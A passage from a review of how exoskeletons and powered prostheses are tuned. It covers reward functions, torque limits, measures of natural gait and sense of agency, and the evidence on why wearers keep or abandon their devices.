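| Luo and colleagues | Muscle effort, recorded movement, balance, smoothness, device energy | 24.3% against no device |
| *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* | Direction of power, smoothness | 19.7% against the device unpowered, 9.1% against no device |
| Yuan and colleagues, energy score only | Hip-muscle energy, smoothness, size of commands | 18.3% against the device unpowered, 7.4% against no device (not significant) |
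| Yuan and colleagues, energy and power scores | The same, with device power added | Not tested |

In tests on people, the controller trained for power did as well as the one trained for energy, although the figures are compatible with anything from 4 percent less to 8 percent more energy use with the energy-trained controller. The controllers also differed in their simulated bodies and training. Even so, the result is a useful check on the simulated ranking, and it does not support the idea that a more faithful reward must produce a better device.

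Yuan and colleagues suggest that the two controllers may have tied because they shared the same hardware. Both usually pushed as hard as the 12 newton-metre limit allowed and timed the push to follow the hip's movement, so two different rewards could lead to nearly the same assistance.

### Whether limits and an off switch are enough

That result supports the main reply to worries about proxies, which is that a wearable device can do little harm. Its torque has a ceiling, researchers restrict the settings in advance, and a wearer who dislikes the result can take the device off. Luo and colleagues' controller also cuts its assistance to zero if the hip's range of movement differs from the recorded movement by more than 50 percent. Yuan and colleagues had an operator with an emergency stop. They also lowered the torque limit from 18 newton-metres in simulation to 12 on people, for comfort and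 to prevent the device from wobbling, neither of which their simulation represented.

The reply is right about sudden, obvious failures in healthy people on a treadmill, but it is less convincing for effects that wearers do not notice or researchers do not measure. Even with the 12 newton-metre limit, the energy-trained controller increased the hip's average range of movement from 44 to 60 degrees, mostly because people lifted the thigh about 20 degrees further forward. The simulation had predicted only a slight change in this forward lift. Lifting the leg higher might help someone clear an obstacle or might tire them over a long day, and researchers can't tell which from a six-minute measurement of energy use.

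Taking the device off also works only for someone who can feel the problem and manage without the device. A person with a leg amputation who removes a badly tuned prosthesis has no leg to walk on, and a paralysed person standing in an exoskeleton cannot simply step out of it.

Limits therefore protect well against extreme settings but poorly against slow or unmeasured harm. A designer can catch much of what they miss by checking more outcomes after the search than the algorithm used during it. Measuring joint load and recovery from a push in each of twenty trials would exhaust the wearer, but measuring them once with the winning setting and once without the device would not.

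## Whether natural movement and a sense of control can be measured

A designer can optimize natural movement or a sense of control, or at least set limits on them, only if they can be measured. A few steps of walking are enough to score how natural a movement is, but the usual score measures how closely the wearer moves like people without an impairment, which may not be what the wearer needs. A sense of control is harder to measure because only the wearer can feel it.

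### Able-bodied walking as the target

The usual measure of natural movement is how closely the angles and moments of the joints match those of able-bodied people. Le, Posh and colleagues (2026), in *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers*, used it to tune a motorized leg that replaces the knee and the ankle. The motors make each joint behave like a spring with a damper. Stiffness, damping and resting angle all change while the foot is on the ground, which leaves 24 numbers to tune. At each moment of that phase, the algorithm receives this reward:

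reward = −20 × [(angle error ÷ angle range)² + (torque error ÷ torque range)² + J + D], added up over the knee and ankle

The ranges come from able-bodied walking. J penalizes jerky torque, and D penalizes negative damping, which would make the joint unstable. A perfect copy scores zero. If the able-bodied knee moves through 20 degrees, an error of 2 degrees adds 0.2 points to the score and an error of 4 degrees adds 0.8.

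The torque error compares able-bodied torque with the torque the settings would produce if the joint moved exactly as an able-bodied joint does. Without this term, the algorithm could make the leg very stiff and force it through the right angles. The leg would look natural but would not give under the wearer's weight.

Three people with above-knee amputations each walked for three minutes with an untuned controller. A simulation then replayed their hip movements and the forces from the ground while testing thousands of settings. When the participants walked with 25 of these settings, the best one improved each person's score by 42 to 59 percent.

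This kind of target is practical because the prosthesis's own sensors can take all the necessary measurements, every clinic can use the same reference data, and the wearer does not have to answer questions. Le and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that more normal movement in the prosthesis can bring the wearer's other joints closer to normal, which may spare those joints extra load.

But natural movement turned out to involve several objectives, and no setting was best for knee angle, ankle angle and torque together. For two of the three people, the setting that copied the knee angle most closely scored worse overall than the untuned controller. Somebody therefore has to decide how much weight to give natural knee movement relative to natural ankle movement.

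Le and colleagues describe able-bodied walking as a benchmark rather than a prescription and acknowledge that their reward leaves out energy use, symmetry and preference. They judged the tuned leg by its angles and torques, so the experiment does not show that the leg felt more natural to the people wearing it.

Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, used a simpler reward to tune the Power Knee. They set targets for only four angles, the largest and smallest knee bend while the foot is on the ground and while the leg swings:

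reward = −(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²) − 0.3 × (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²)

Each x is the error in one angle, divided by half that angle's permitted range. Each a is the latest change to one of the knee's four settings, so the algorithm avoids large jumps. Three non-disabled people wore the knee on an adapter and reached the targets after 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking.

One of them tried a second set of targets, in which the knee bent 50 degrees during the swing instead of 63. The algorithm came within half a degree of the new angle. But his swing varied more from step to step, and the researchers suspect he felt that his toes were too close to the ground. The algorithm reached both sets of targets, so we can't tell from its success which set was better for him.

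### When copying makes people unsteady

Both of those experiments took place on level ground. Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mode-Unified, Continuous, and Biomimetic Control Strategy*, used recordings of able-bodied people to build one controller for level ground, ramps and stairs. Ten people with above-knee amputations tested it on a motorized knee and ankle.

Copying the able-bodied angles at heel contact made wearers unsteady on the way down, because the prosthetic knee was too bent and the toes pointed too far downwards as the foot landed. The team changed the angles by up to 10 degrees so that the leg landed straighter.

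Kim and colleagues also chose not to copy the large knee moment that appears early in each downward step. In an able-bodied person, the thigh muscles produce this moment by resisting as the knee bends, which lowers the body gently. A motor that reproduced it as a strong supporting torque would work against the bending that a prosthesis user relies on to get down the stairs. They conclude that reproducing able-bodied joint behaviour directly is "neither feasible nor necessarily desirable".

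The team noticed the unsteadiness while preparing the leg for the tests, and they do not report measurements comparing balance with and without the correction. The unsteadiness is still a serious warning because it affects the moment when the wearer is about to put their weight on the leg. The able-bodied data were otherwise useful. As the slope changed, the wearers' knee angles and peak knee moments followed the able-bodied trends closely, with squared correlations of 0.75 to 0.99.

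Wearers may also have reasons to move differently. The prosthetic knee tended to pause just before the foot landed, and Kim and colleagues suggest that people may have been making sure the leg was ready to take their weight. An algorithm that rewarded resemblance to natural movement would penalize this pause and so tend to remove it.

For someone with one prosthesis, the machine could instead try to match the movement of the other leg. Users in the stiffness experiment by Clites and colleagues seemed to like their two ankles to move alike. But matching requires sensors on the other leg, and it would not help a person whose legs are both impaired. The machine would also copy any limp the other leg had developed to compensate for the prosthesis.

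Able-bodied data are therefore a sensible place to start tuning, especially when a device has too many settings for a person to try them all, but they are a poor final objective. Once the movement is roughly right, a designer should allow departures from the able-bodied pattern that make the wearer steadier or more comfortable.

### Measuring the sense of agency

Sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions. Psychologists think it depends on a match between the movement a person intends, the sensations they expect from it and the sensations they get. An exoskeleton can disrupt this match by moving a leg earlier or harder than its wearer expected.

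The simplest way to measure agency is to ask people about it. Schäfer and colleagues gave four statements, adapted from earlier research, to people who had tuned a hip exoskeleton by feel. The statements were about whether the exoskeleton moved as the wearer wanted, whether the wearer felt they were controlling its movements, whether they felt they were causing them, and whether they expected it to move in the same way as their legs. People marked their agreement with each statement on a line, and the researchers converted the marks to numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged them.

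With timing tasks, researchers can study the sense of control without asking people about it. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (2002), Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras had people press a key, which produced a tone 250 milliseconds later. The participants watched a clock hand and reported where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. They judged the press to be about 15 milliseconds later, and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, than when either happened alone, so the gap seemed to shrink to 189 milliseconds. When the researchers instead made the finger twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the gap seemed to grow to 308 milliseconds. Many researchers use the shrinking, known as intentional binding, as a sign that people feel in control of an action.

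Researchers dispute what this effect measures. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (Buehner, 2012) reports that the gap also shrinks when people watch a machine press the key, and argues that the effect reflects a belief about cause rather than a feeling of control. The task is also hard to adapt to walking, where the device's push and the leg's movement overlap and no separate tone follows. Each judgement is imprecise, so researchers need many of them for every setting. A questionnaire is more practical for tuning an exoskeleton, although people's answers may depend on what they think the researchers want to hear.

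### Whether a lower agency score means a worse device

Schäfer's participants walked for one minute with the exoskeleton giving no torque and for one minute with the assistance they had chosen. Half did them in the opposite order, and nobody knew in advance what the device would do. The average agency score was 0.80 with zero torque and 0.49 with assistance. Only one person felt more in control with the assistance on.

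The wearers had picked the timing of the assistance themselves, and it reduced their energy use, so the lower agency score does not mean that the assistance made the device worse. Some loss of agency is also built into the questions, because wearers are correct when they report that they do not cause all of the exoskeleton's movements, and an algorithm that maximized this score alone would probably turn the motors off.

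The drop in agency could still point to a real problem. The wearers had chosen when the exoskeleton pushed but not how hard, and nobody asked whether they would have accepted less help in return for more control. Schäfer and colleagues compare their result with an earlier reaching experiment, in which a machine's help lowered agency by 0.08 when it was correct and 0.20 when it was incorrect. The exoskeleton lowered agency by 0.31, which they take as a sign that its assistance could be improved.

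That comparison is loose because the tasks and machines differed so much. Inexperience could also explain much of the drop, because novices may need time to learn what a device will do before its pushes feel like part of their own walking. Repeating the questionnaire after several days of practice would show whether the score recovers. Schäfer and colleagues say their study was not designed to link agency to the quality of assistance, which would require scores for several torque profiles.

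### How much the machine should decide

A prosthetic hand allows a clearer test, because researchers can change which actions the machine triggers. *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (Zaman, Shi and Jiang, 2026) compared three ways of controlling the same hand. In the autonomous mode, a neural network triggered both grasp and release, using a camera on the wrist and sensors in the fingers. In the hybrid mode, the network triggered the grasp and the user triggered the release by flapping their elbow, which a motion sensor on the arm detected. In the manual mode, the user triggered both actions with the elbow.

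Eleven able-bodied people and one man born with underdeveloped hands tried every mode with a ball, a box and a full mustard bottle. They rated control and ease of use from 1 to 5 and said which mode they would prefer for daily use. People who could not choose between two modes split their vote.

| Result | Autonomous | Hybrid | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control | 2.25 | 3.25 | 4.17 |
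| Ease of use | 3.33 | 4.00 | 3.42 |
| Successful grasps | 93% | 91% | 95% |
| Successful releases | 78% | 96% | 96% |
| Votes for daily use | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

The feeling of control rose with each decision the user took over, so people can clearly notice the difference. But the mode with the strongest feeling of control got the fewest votes. Zaman and colleagues think people found it tiring to trigger every action and care more about convenience than precision.

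The votes are weak evidence for this, since an even split would have given each mode four votes. Speed may also have mattered. The researchers informally estimated that a grasp and release took 2 to 3 seconds in the autonomous mode and 5 to 6 in the manual mode. A faster trigger might have made manual control more popular without changing who controlled the hand. The autonomous hand also fascinated several participants, and the novelty could wear off.

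Going by the release figures, user control seems most useful for letting go of objects. The autonomous hand grasped about as well as the others but often failed to let go correctly. Such systems tend to release an object when it is close to a surface, which works poorly if the user wants to hand it to somebody. Letting the user control the release, while the machine still controlled the grasp, removed most of these failures. The man with the limb difference was most comfortable with manual control because it was predictable, but said he would choose the autonomous mode for daily use if it became more reliable.

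A machine can also be acceptable without feeling like part of the body. Columbaro, Vasile and colleagues (2026), in *WATCH, LEARN, ASSIST*, tested a prosthetic hand that controlled its own wrist and fingers while the user moved it through space. Twenty able-bodied people used it to move objects and to pour from a pitcher into a mug, completing between 78.5 and 97 percent of attempts depending on the task. Afterwards, 55 percent agreed that the hand moved naturally and 65 percent said they would like to use the system frequently, but 65 percent disagreed that the hand felt like their own. At least six of the 20 therefore wanted to use the system frequently even though the hand did not feel like theirs.

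Feeling that a hand is one's own is different from feeling in control of it, although researchers treat both as parts of embodiment, the sense that a device belongs to the body. The participants also still had their own hand and wore the prosthesis on an adapter, which may have made it harder to accept as theirs. Columbaro and colleagues did not test a manual mode, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to the hand's autonomy. The study shows that movement can seem natural to people who feel little ownership of the device, so a designer can't use one rating in place of the other.

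A person using a feeding robot may not move at all. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) asked people with mobility impairments about a robot arm that picks up food and brings it to the mouth. The participants did not prefer a partly autonomous robot to one with little autonomy. They preferred to control the robot by voice when eating alone and through a web page when eating with others. The best way to share control may therefore depend on whether the user is eating alone, which no measurement of the user's body would show.

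Wheelchairs with shared control show why the amount of automation is a poor measure of lost control. Many of them blend the user's steering with a computer's:

steering = (1 − α) × user's command + α × computer's command

Here α is the computer's share, from 0 to 1. Suppose the user steers straight ahead, the computer commands a 20-degree turn to avoid a door frame, and α is 0.5. The chair turns 10 degrees, which the user did not ask for. If both had commanded 20 degrees, the chair would have turned 20 degrees for any α. The user is likely to notice a loss of control mainly when the two commands differ, so a designer could reduce that loss by predicting the user's intention better, without reducing the computer's share.

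### What a usable measure would need

A measure is useful for tuning only if it can distinguish between settings that give similar amounts of help. The agency questionnaire easily separated a working exoskeleton from an idle one, but that is a large difference. In the reaching experiment, the measured difference between correct and incorrect help was only 0.12. If differences between two exoskeleton settings varied from person to person as much as Schäfer's results imply, researchers would need roughly 35 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. To tune the machine for one person, the wearer would have to rate each setting repeatedly, and nobody has reported how consistently a wearer scores the same setting.

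Speed is less of a problem, since a one-minute walk and four questions for each of 20 settings would take perhaps half an hour, similar to methods that ask wearers to compare settings. Measuring joint angles is faster still. But the answers to the questions, like quick choices between settings, may reflect a beginner's first impression.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether these measures predict what people later choose. In the experiment by Zaman and colleagues, feeling in control did not predict the votes, which came from a single session. A better test would offer wearers several settings that save similar amounts of energy but differ in their scores for agency or natural movement. Wearers would switch freely between them for a few weeks while the device recorded which they used. If they kept returning to the higher-scoring settings, designers would have a reason to optimize the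 score.

Designers may not need a separate measure of the sense of control if wearers can compare settings directly, because people who care about control will take it into account when they choose. A score is more useful for explaining their choice. If someone rejects a setting that is comfortable and saves energy, a low score for sense of control would be a reason to change when the device pushes, or to let the wearer trigger the push.

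A device could also record how often its wearer overrides it. Zaman and colleagues added a mode in which the hand acted by itself but the user could reverse any action with the elbow. The man with the limb difference tried it informally and preferred it to the other three modes. Counting reversals would take no extra time and would show which decisions the machine was getting wrong. But a low count could also mean that the user had stopped overriding the machine because doing so was too tiring, so a designer would still have to ask the user.

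## What decides whether people keep using a device

Most experiments on energy use, joint load, comfort and control end after a few hours or days of wear, so they can't show which of these qualities, if any, makes people keep using a device. The longest record of people giving up their devices, and why, comes from arm prostheses.

### Giving up an arm prosthesis

In 2007, Biddiss and Chau reviewed 25 years of research and found that about one person in five rejected their arm prosthesis. They also listed advances they expected to make powered prostheses more useful, comfortable and attractive. For *Current rates of prosthetic usage in upper-limb amputees* (2020), researchers in Austria wrote to 68 people who had lost a hand or arm in an accident. Twenty-five replied, and 11 (44 percent) did not use a prosthesis. People who lost the limb after 2006 were no more likely to use a prosthesis than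 those who lost the limb earlier.

The comparison is too small to rule out real progress. It included 13 people from the earlier period and 11 from the later one, so the true rate of use could have risen or fallen by about 40 percentage points. The 44 percent rejection rate is also uncertain, because 43 of the 68 people did not reply. If all 43 were using a prosthesis, the rate would be 16 percent, and if none were, it would be 79 percent.

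The rate is probably higher than the older one partly because of who took part. Earlier surveys mostly recruited people through prosthetics clinics, which lose touch with patients who stop using their prostheses. The Austrian team found people through hospital records. Also, most of those who replied had lost an arm above the elbow, and rejection is more common among people with such amputations.

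In an Austrian survey, among people who had rejected a prosthesis, seven mentioned comfort, seven weight and five function. Austria's public health system pays for prostheses, so cost was not the obstacle. In the United States, according to the same survey, up to 48 percent of people who do not wear their prostheses have said that cost influenced them.

People also tend to give up early. Of the five non-users who had tried a prosthesis and said how long they had used it, four had stopped within a month. Tuning that helps only after long practice could therefore come too late for some people.

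The review *Upper limb prostheses* also finds no clear fall in rejection. It suggests this is because engineers have mostly worked on dexterity, for example by adding movable joints, while users care more about having a hand that is reliable, comfortable and easy to control.

### Skill in the laboratory and use at home

A myoelectric hand has motors that respond to electrical signals from muscles in the remaining part of the arm. *Upper limb activity in myoelectric prosthesis users* (Chadwell, Kenney and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who handle such a hand skilfully also use it more in daily life. Twenty users each tried ten times to pick up a cylinder, turn it on its side and put it into a tube. The researchers recorded how often each person succeeded, how long it took, how the hand and forearm moved, and where the person looked.

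The same people then wore a motion sensor on each wrist for a week. For each minute, the researchers calculated how much of the movement came from the natural arm:

reliance on the natural arm = natural arm's movement ÷ movement of both arms × 100

The natural arm supplied 80 percent of the typical user's arm movement while they wore the prosthesis, four times as much as the prosthesis did. In 20 people without limb loss, the dominant arm supplied 51 percent.

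None of the ten measures of skill had a statistically significant correlation with reliance, wearing time or three other measures of everyday activity. Two or three of the 50 correlations would normally be significant by chance alone, so finding none is notable. But a sample of 20 people can reliably reveal only fairly strong links. The participants had also had a myoelectric prosthesis for 20 years on average, so the sample probably included few people who had given up because they found the hand too difficult. Skill could still matter in the first month, even if it makes little difference afterwards.

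Wearing time was also a poor guide to use. One person who wore the prosthetic hand all day relied on the natural arm for 87 percent of movement. The person who used both arms most evenly, relying on the natural arm for 67 percent, wore the hand for 41 hours in the week, taking it off and putting it back on throughout the day. The sensors could not detect the hand opening and closing, so these percentages miss part of what people do with a prosthesis.

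A designer who tuned a prosthetic hand to complete a grasping test faster might therefore improve the score without changing how much people used the hand. The only clear link was that people who had owned a myoelectric hand for longer relied less on their natural arm, either because they had learned to use the prosthesis or because those who got little from it had dropped out.

### A powered ankle at home

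*The influence of powered prostheses on user perspectives, metabolics, and activity* (Kim, Wensman and colleagues, 2021) measured energy use, daily activity and user opinion in the same people. Ten men with one leg amputated below the knee completed the experiment, each using his own unpowered prosthesis and the BiOM powered ankle in random order. They had at least three weeks with the BiOM before the laboratory tests, and sensors recorded their walking at home with both devices.

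On average, the men took 4,770 steps a day with their own prosthesis and 4,760 with the powered one, with no detectable difference in energy use or walking speed. Six preferred the powered ankle and four preferred their own. Their preferences did not detectably correlate with changes in energy use or speed.

The table shows the five men who said walking was easier with the powered ankle. A change in energy use is "clear" if it is larger than the day-to-day error of the measurement.

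| Person | Felt he could walk for longer | Energy used per distance | Change in daily steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Clearly lower | −280 |
| 2 | Yes | No clear change | +2,280 |
| 4 | Yes | No clear change | −2,320 |
| 11 | Yes | Clearly higher | −670 |
| 12 | No | No clear change | −1,680 |

Only one of the five clearly saved energy, and only one, a different man, walked more. How much people walk in a fortnight also depends on the weather, their work and their habits, so step counts may be a poor way to judge a prosthesis. The experiment was also small. Going by the individual results, the true average effect could be an increase or a decrease of about 1,000 steps a day, and ten people are enough to reliably detect only a very strong correlation, of about 0.8.

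Men who preferred the powered ankle also tended to feel that it let them walk faster, further and more easily, even where this did not match the measurements. If such feelings decide which prosthesis a person wears, energy use measured with a breathing mask would be a poor predictor of that choice.

The complaints were mostly about hardware. Six men said the battery ran out too soon, and others mentioned bulk, noise and weight. When its battery is flat, a powered ankle works only as a heavy passive one. Kim and colleagues suggest that some users may go out only when they have several charged batteries with them.

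People who prefer an ankle for a few weeks may not keep using it. Two of the ten men owned a BiOM and had used it regularly for at least six months. When they switched ankles, one man's energy use, steps and speed changed in the opposite direction from the other's. People may therefore keep a powered ankle even if it doesn't save them energy, although two men are very little evidence.

### Walking exoskeletons after paralysis

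*Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* (Spungen, Dematt and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of whether people who can't walk without an exoskeleton will use one at home. The US Department of Veterans Affairs ran the trial at 15 centres with 161 people who had spinal cord injuries. All could use a wheelchair as usual, and half also received a ReWalk powered exoskeleton to take home for four months after training.

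The main goals were worthwhile improvements in mental health and in physical problems such as pain and bladder difficulties. A further goal was to lose at least a kilogram of body fat.

| Outcome | Exoskeleton and wheelchair | Wheelchair only |
|---|---|---|
| Better mental health | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| Fewer physical problems | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Loss of body fat | 17.9% | 19.3% |

The researchers counted everyone who left the trial early as not having improved, including 28 people forced out by the pandemic. Among those who finished, the results were still close, with mental health improving in 27 percent of the exoskeleton group and 25 percent of the other group.

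People hardly used the exoskeleton. They reported an average of 86 minutes of use a week and covered about 2.5 km a month. One person walked 26 km in a month and another about 100 metres. Of the 403 reasons participants gave for not using it, 44 percent were that no companion was available, 17 percent were illness and 14 percent were being busy. The US Food and Drug Administration requires a trained companion to be present when someone uses such a machine at home.

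Low use may explain why health did not improve in the home trial. Participants took about 4,300 to 6,200 steps a month on average, while people who walked under supervision in a hospital in an earlier trial took roughly 17,000. Researchers have also reported better body composition and bowel function after supervised training. But within the home trial, people who took more steps did not have detectably better results.

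Participants with the exoskeleton reported more overall improvement in their condition than the wheelchair group. They knew which group they were in, so hope or gratitude could have raised their ratings. Standing up and walking into a restaurant may also matter to people in ways that the health questionnaires did not cover. *Exoskeleton home and community use in people with complete spinal cord injury* (van Dijsseldonk, van Nes and colleagues, 2020) describes a smaller experiment that is consistent with this second explanation. Fourteen people borrowed a ReWalk and typically used it on 9 of 16 days. According to Spungen and colleagues, these people used it little overall but were satisfied with it for exercise and social events.

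The main obstacle was the need for a companion, which none of the objectives an algorithm might minimize would have revealed. A ReWalk that took half as much energy to use would still have gone unused on days when no companion could come.

### Back and arm supports at work

In tests, workplace devices usually reduce the load they are built to reduce, but few trials last long enough to show whether workers keep wearing them. *Mapping the evidence on occupational exoskeleton use for the workforce*, a review, found that most evaluations lasted two hours or less. It also cites research in which discomfort increased after two to four hours of continuous wear, which is about when many tests end.

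In *Acceptance of an upper body exoskeleton for occupational tasks among soldiers* (Schubert and Weidner, 2026), 27 soldiers tried a shoulder exoskeleton that had reduced muscle activity by 29 to 41 percent in the laboratory. They used it for about half an hour while lifting, spraying vehicles and rescuing casualties, and on average rated it fairly easy to operate. This is encouraging, but such a short trial is weak evidence of how they would rate it after a whole shift.

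Four hours of wear is a better test of whether people will keep using a device than a brief trial. In *Active back exosuits demonstrate positive usability perceptions that drive intention-to-use*, Hess et al. (2024) had 146 warehouse workers wear a powered back exosuit for four hours, and 80 percent were willing to continue in a longer study. Those workers were more likely than the rest to say that the suit helped them and did not get in the way of their job.

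People who are willing to try a device may still stop using it, even if they believe it could help them. *User Experiences and Adoption Factors for a Back-Support Exosuit in Automotive Logistics* (2025) reports interviews with 24 workers up to 18 months after they received a soft back support. Most thought it might help them, but only 11 were still wearing it. Whether they kept using it depended mostly on comfort, ease of use and how well it suited their job, and some complained of heat. The interviews included both people who had stopped and people who had not, so 11 out of 24 is not a reliable estimate of how many workers keep using the device.

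The benefits can last. In *The impact of 24 weeks of back-support exoskeleton use*, Jakobsen, Madeleine and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 20 warehouse workers to work with or without a spring-loaded back support. In lifting tests, the device reduced lower back muscle activity, and workers found the lifts less tiring. Those who had it also rated their work as less intense over the 24 weeks, although some disliked its size and how it restricted their movement. The trial was too small to show an effect on injuries or sick leave.

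*Usability, User Acceptance, and Health Outcomes of Arm-Support Exoskeleton Use* (2022) describes a larger trial in nine car factories, where 65 workers had an arm support for overhead work and 133 did not. Over 18 months, the wearers consistently said the device reduced the strain on their shoulders, neck and back, and they may have needed fewer medical visits. But the two groups' ratings of discomfort and work intensity did not differ significantly overall. The workers who intended to keep using the device were mainly those who thought it fitted well, felt comfortable and let them do their job properly.

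*Exploratory field testing of passive exoskeletons in several manufacturing environments* (2022) lists similar factors: comfort, suitability for the task, a feeling of safety and a belief that the device is useful. Muscle activity is not among them, although a worker who feels less strain will presumably find a device more useful. Hofstetter, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Ambivalent acceptance of active exoskeletons in long-term care*, describe nursing home staff as torn between the help a powered device gave with particular tasks and the practical constraints of wearing it.

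These results are mostly about intentions, and an employee may give a more favourable answer to a researcher than to a colleague. They also come from devices with fixed or simple controls, so nobody has tested whether tuning a workplace device to the wearer would keep people using it longer.

Companies now sell lightweight powered hip exoskeletons directly to hikers and other consumers. Sales figures and early reviews show initial interest but not continued use. Device logs would be better evidence because they could show how many buyers still switch the exoskeletons on six months later.

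### What insurers and regulators count as a benefit

Many people can get an expensive device only if someone else pays, so the payer's idea of a benefit matters as well as the wearer's. Medicare, the US public insurer for people over 65 and some disabled people, sorts users of artificial legs into levels from K0 to K4 by how well they could walk with one. Someone at K2 can manage low barriers such as kerbs, and someone at K3 can also vary their walking speed.

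Medicare long covered microprocessor knees only for people at mobility level K3 or above. In September 2024 it extended coverage to K2, the group in which a later randomized trial found fewer falls with these knees. Reserving the most protective knees for the people who walk best makes sense if the benefit is better walking, but much less sense if it is fewer falls.

The levels may still reflect a real difference between users. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier trial of the powered ankle in which people at K4 used less energy with it and people at K3 did not. Nine of the ten participants in their own study were at K3, which may be one reason they found no average energy saving.

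Medicare began counting walking exoskeletons as braces in January 2024. The law defines a brace as a device that supports a weak body part or restricts the movement of an injured one. A machine can meet that definition without saving energy or improving quality of life. Later that year, Medicare set a payment of about $91,000 for one, and the Department of Veterans Affairs also provides exoskeletons to eligible veterans. Spungen and colleagues treat these decisions as evidence of the technology's importance, although their trial found no gain in the outcomes it was designed to improve.

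The two positions can be reconciled. An insurer pays for a wheelchair because it lets a person get around, whether or not it cures depression. Similarly, the veterans could not have walked those 2.5 km a month without the exoskeleton. But given the exoskeleton's price, it matters whether a person will use it for years or abandon it after two months, and a walking test in a clinic cannot show that.

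The FDA has to judge whether a device is safe and works as intended, and it requires users to have a companion to protect those who could fall and break a bone. That requirement also led to the most common reason for not walking at home. Engineers could remove this conflict between safety and use by building an exoskeleton that balances itself, which would probably increase use more than any refinement of the torque.

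### How much the controller can change

Several conditions usually have to be met before someone uses a device. Suppose an exoskeleton requires a companion, who is available on half of all days. The user is well and free on 80 percent of days, the weather is suitable on 90 percent, and the user wants to walk in the exoskeleton on 70 percent. If these conditions are independent, the user will use it on about 25 percent of days. A much better controller might raise the 70 percent to 90, which would raise use to about 32 percent of days. With the original controller, an exoskeleton that needed no companion would be used on about 50 percent of days.

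The figures are invented, but they illustrate how an improvement that people clearly feel can barely show up in a record of daily use. Low use therefore does not necessarily mean that an algorithm chose the wrong objective.

No controller setting will make a badly fitting arm socket comfortable or a heavy prosthetic hand light, but settings do affect some other obstacles to use. Stronger assistance drains the battery sooner and makes more noise. A setting that gave slightly less push and lasted until evening might have been better for the men whose powered ankles ran out of charge. An algorithm could choose that setting only if its objective included the device's energy use as well as the wearer's.

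Training and support may matter as much as hardware. In the editorial *Beyond the Device*, Toda (2026) argues that whether people keep or abandon arm prostheses depends mainly on how soon rehabilitation starts, how well it is organized, and whether they have a say in the decisions. Toda relies partly on the Austrian survey, in which people who had found their training useful were more likely to use a prosthesis, and neither of the two people who had received no training used one.

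Good training plausibly helps people keep using a prosthesis, especially since many give up within weeks. But people who like their prosthesis may remember the training more kindly, and the number of hours of training had no detectable effect on use. The researchers take this to mean that the quality of training matters more than the quantity. With 25 people, it could equally mean that the survey was too small to detect the effect of either.

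### A trial of continued use

To find out which objective keeps people using a device, researchers would have to give everyone the same device and vary only the tuning. In one group, an algorithm would minimize the wearer's energy use within limits set by comfort. In a second, wearers would choose their own settings. A third would get a standard profile, to show whether individual tuning matters. As wearers gained practice, the algorithm would retune the devices in the first group, and wearers in the second would choose their settings again.

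Half the people in each group should also receive extra fitting visits and coaching. The same trial would then also test whether support matters more than tuning, without more participants. Everyone would get the device free, with spare batteries and prompt repairs, so that price and breakdowns did not hide the effects of support and tuning.

The trial should last about a year and follow everyone from the first day, including those who stop in the first week. If 50 percent of one group and 70 percent of another were still using the device at the end, researchers would need about 90 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would require about 270 people, somewhat more than the 198 in the car factories.

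Researchers could measure energy saving, muscle activity, comfort and sense of control before people take the device home and again after a month, then check which of these predict use a year later. A trial of about 85 people could detect a modest correlation of 0.3.

Diaries would not be reliable enough to record use. In the experiment by Chadwell and colleagues, six of the 20 participants did not keep a complete diary, and another overestimated their wearing time by 53 hours in one week. The trial planned in *Practical applicability and effectiveness of passive, back-support exoskeletons in logistics and care* combines diaries with a motion sensor in the device, which is a good model. However, its workers will be told to wear the support for at least three-quarters of their lifting, and a trial of what people choose to do should let them decide how much to wear it.

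For a powered device, the log should also record when the assistance was on, because people can wear a machine without using it. Researchers would have to ask people why they stopped, since the log would look the same for someone who gave up because a strap hurt and someone who no longer needed the device.
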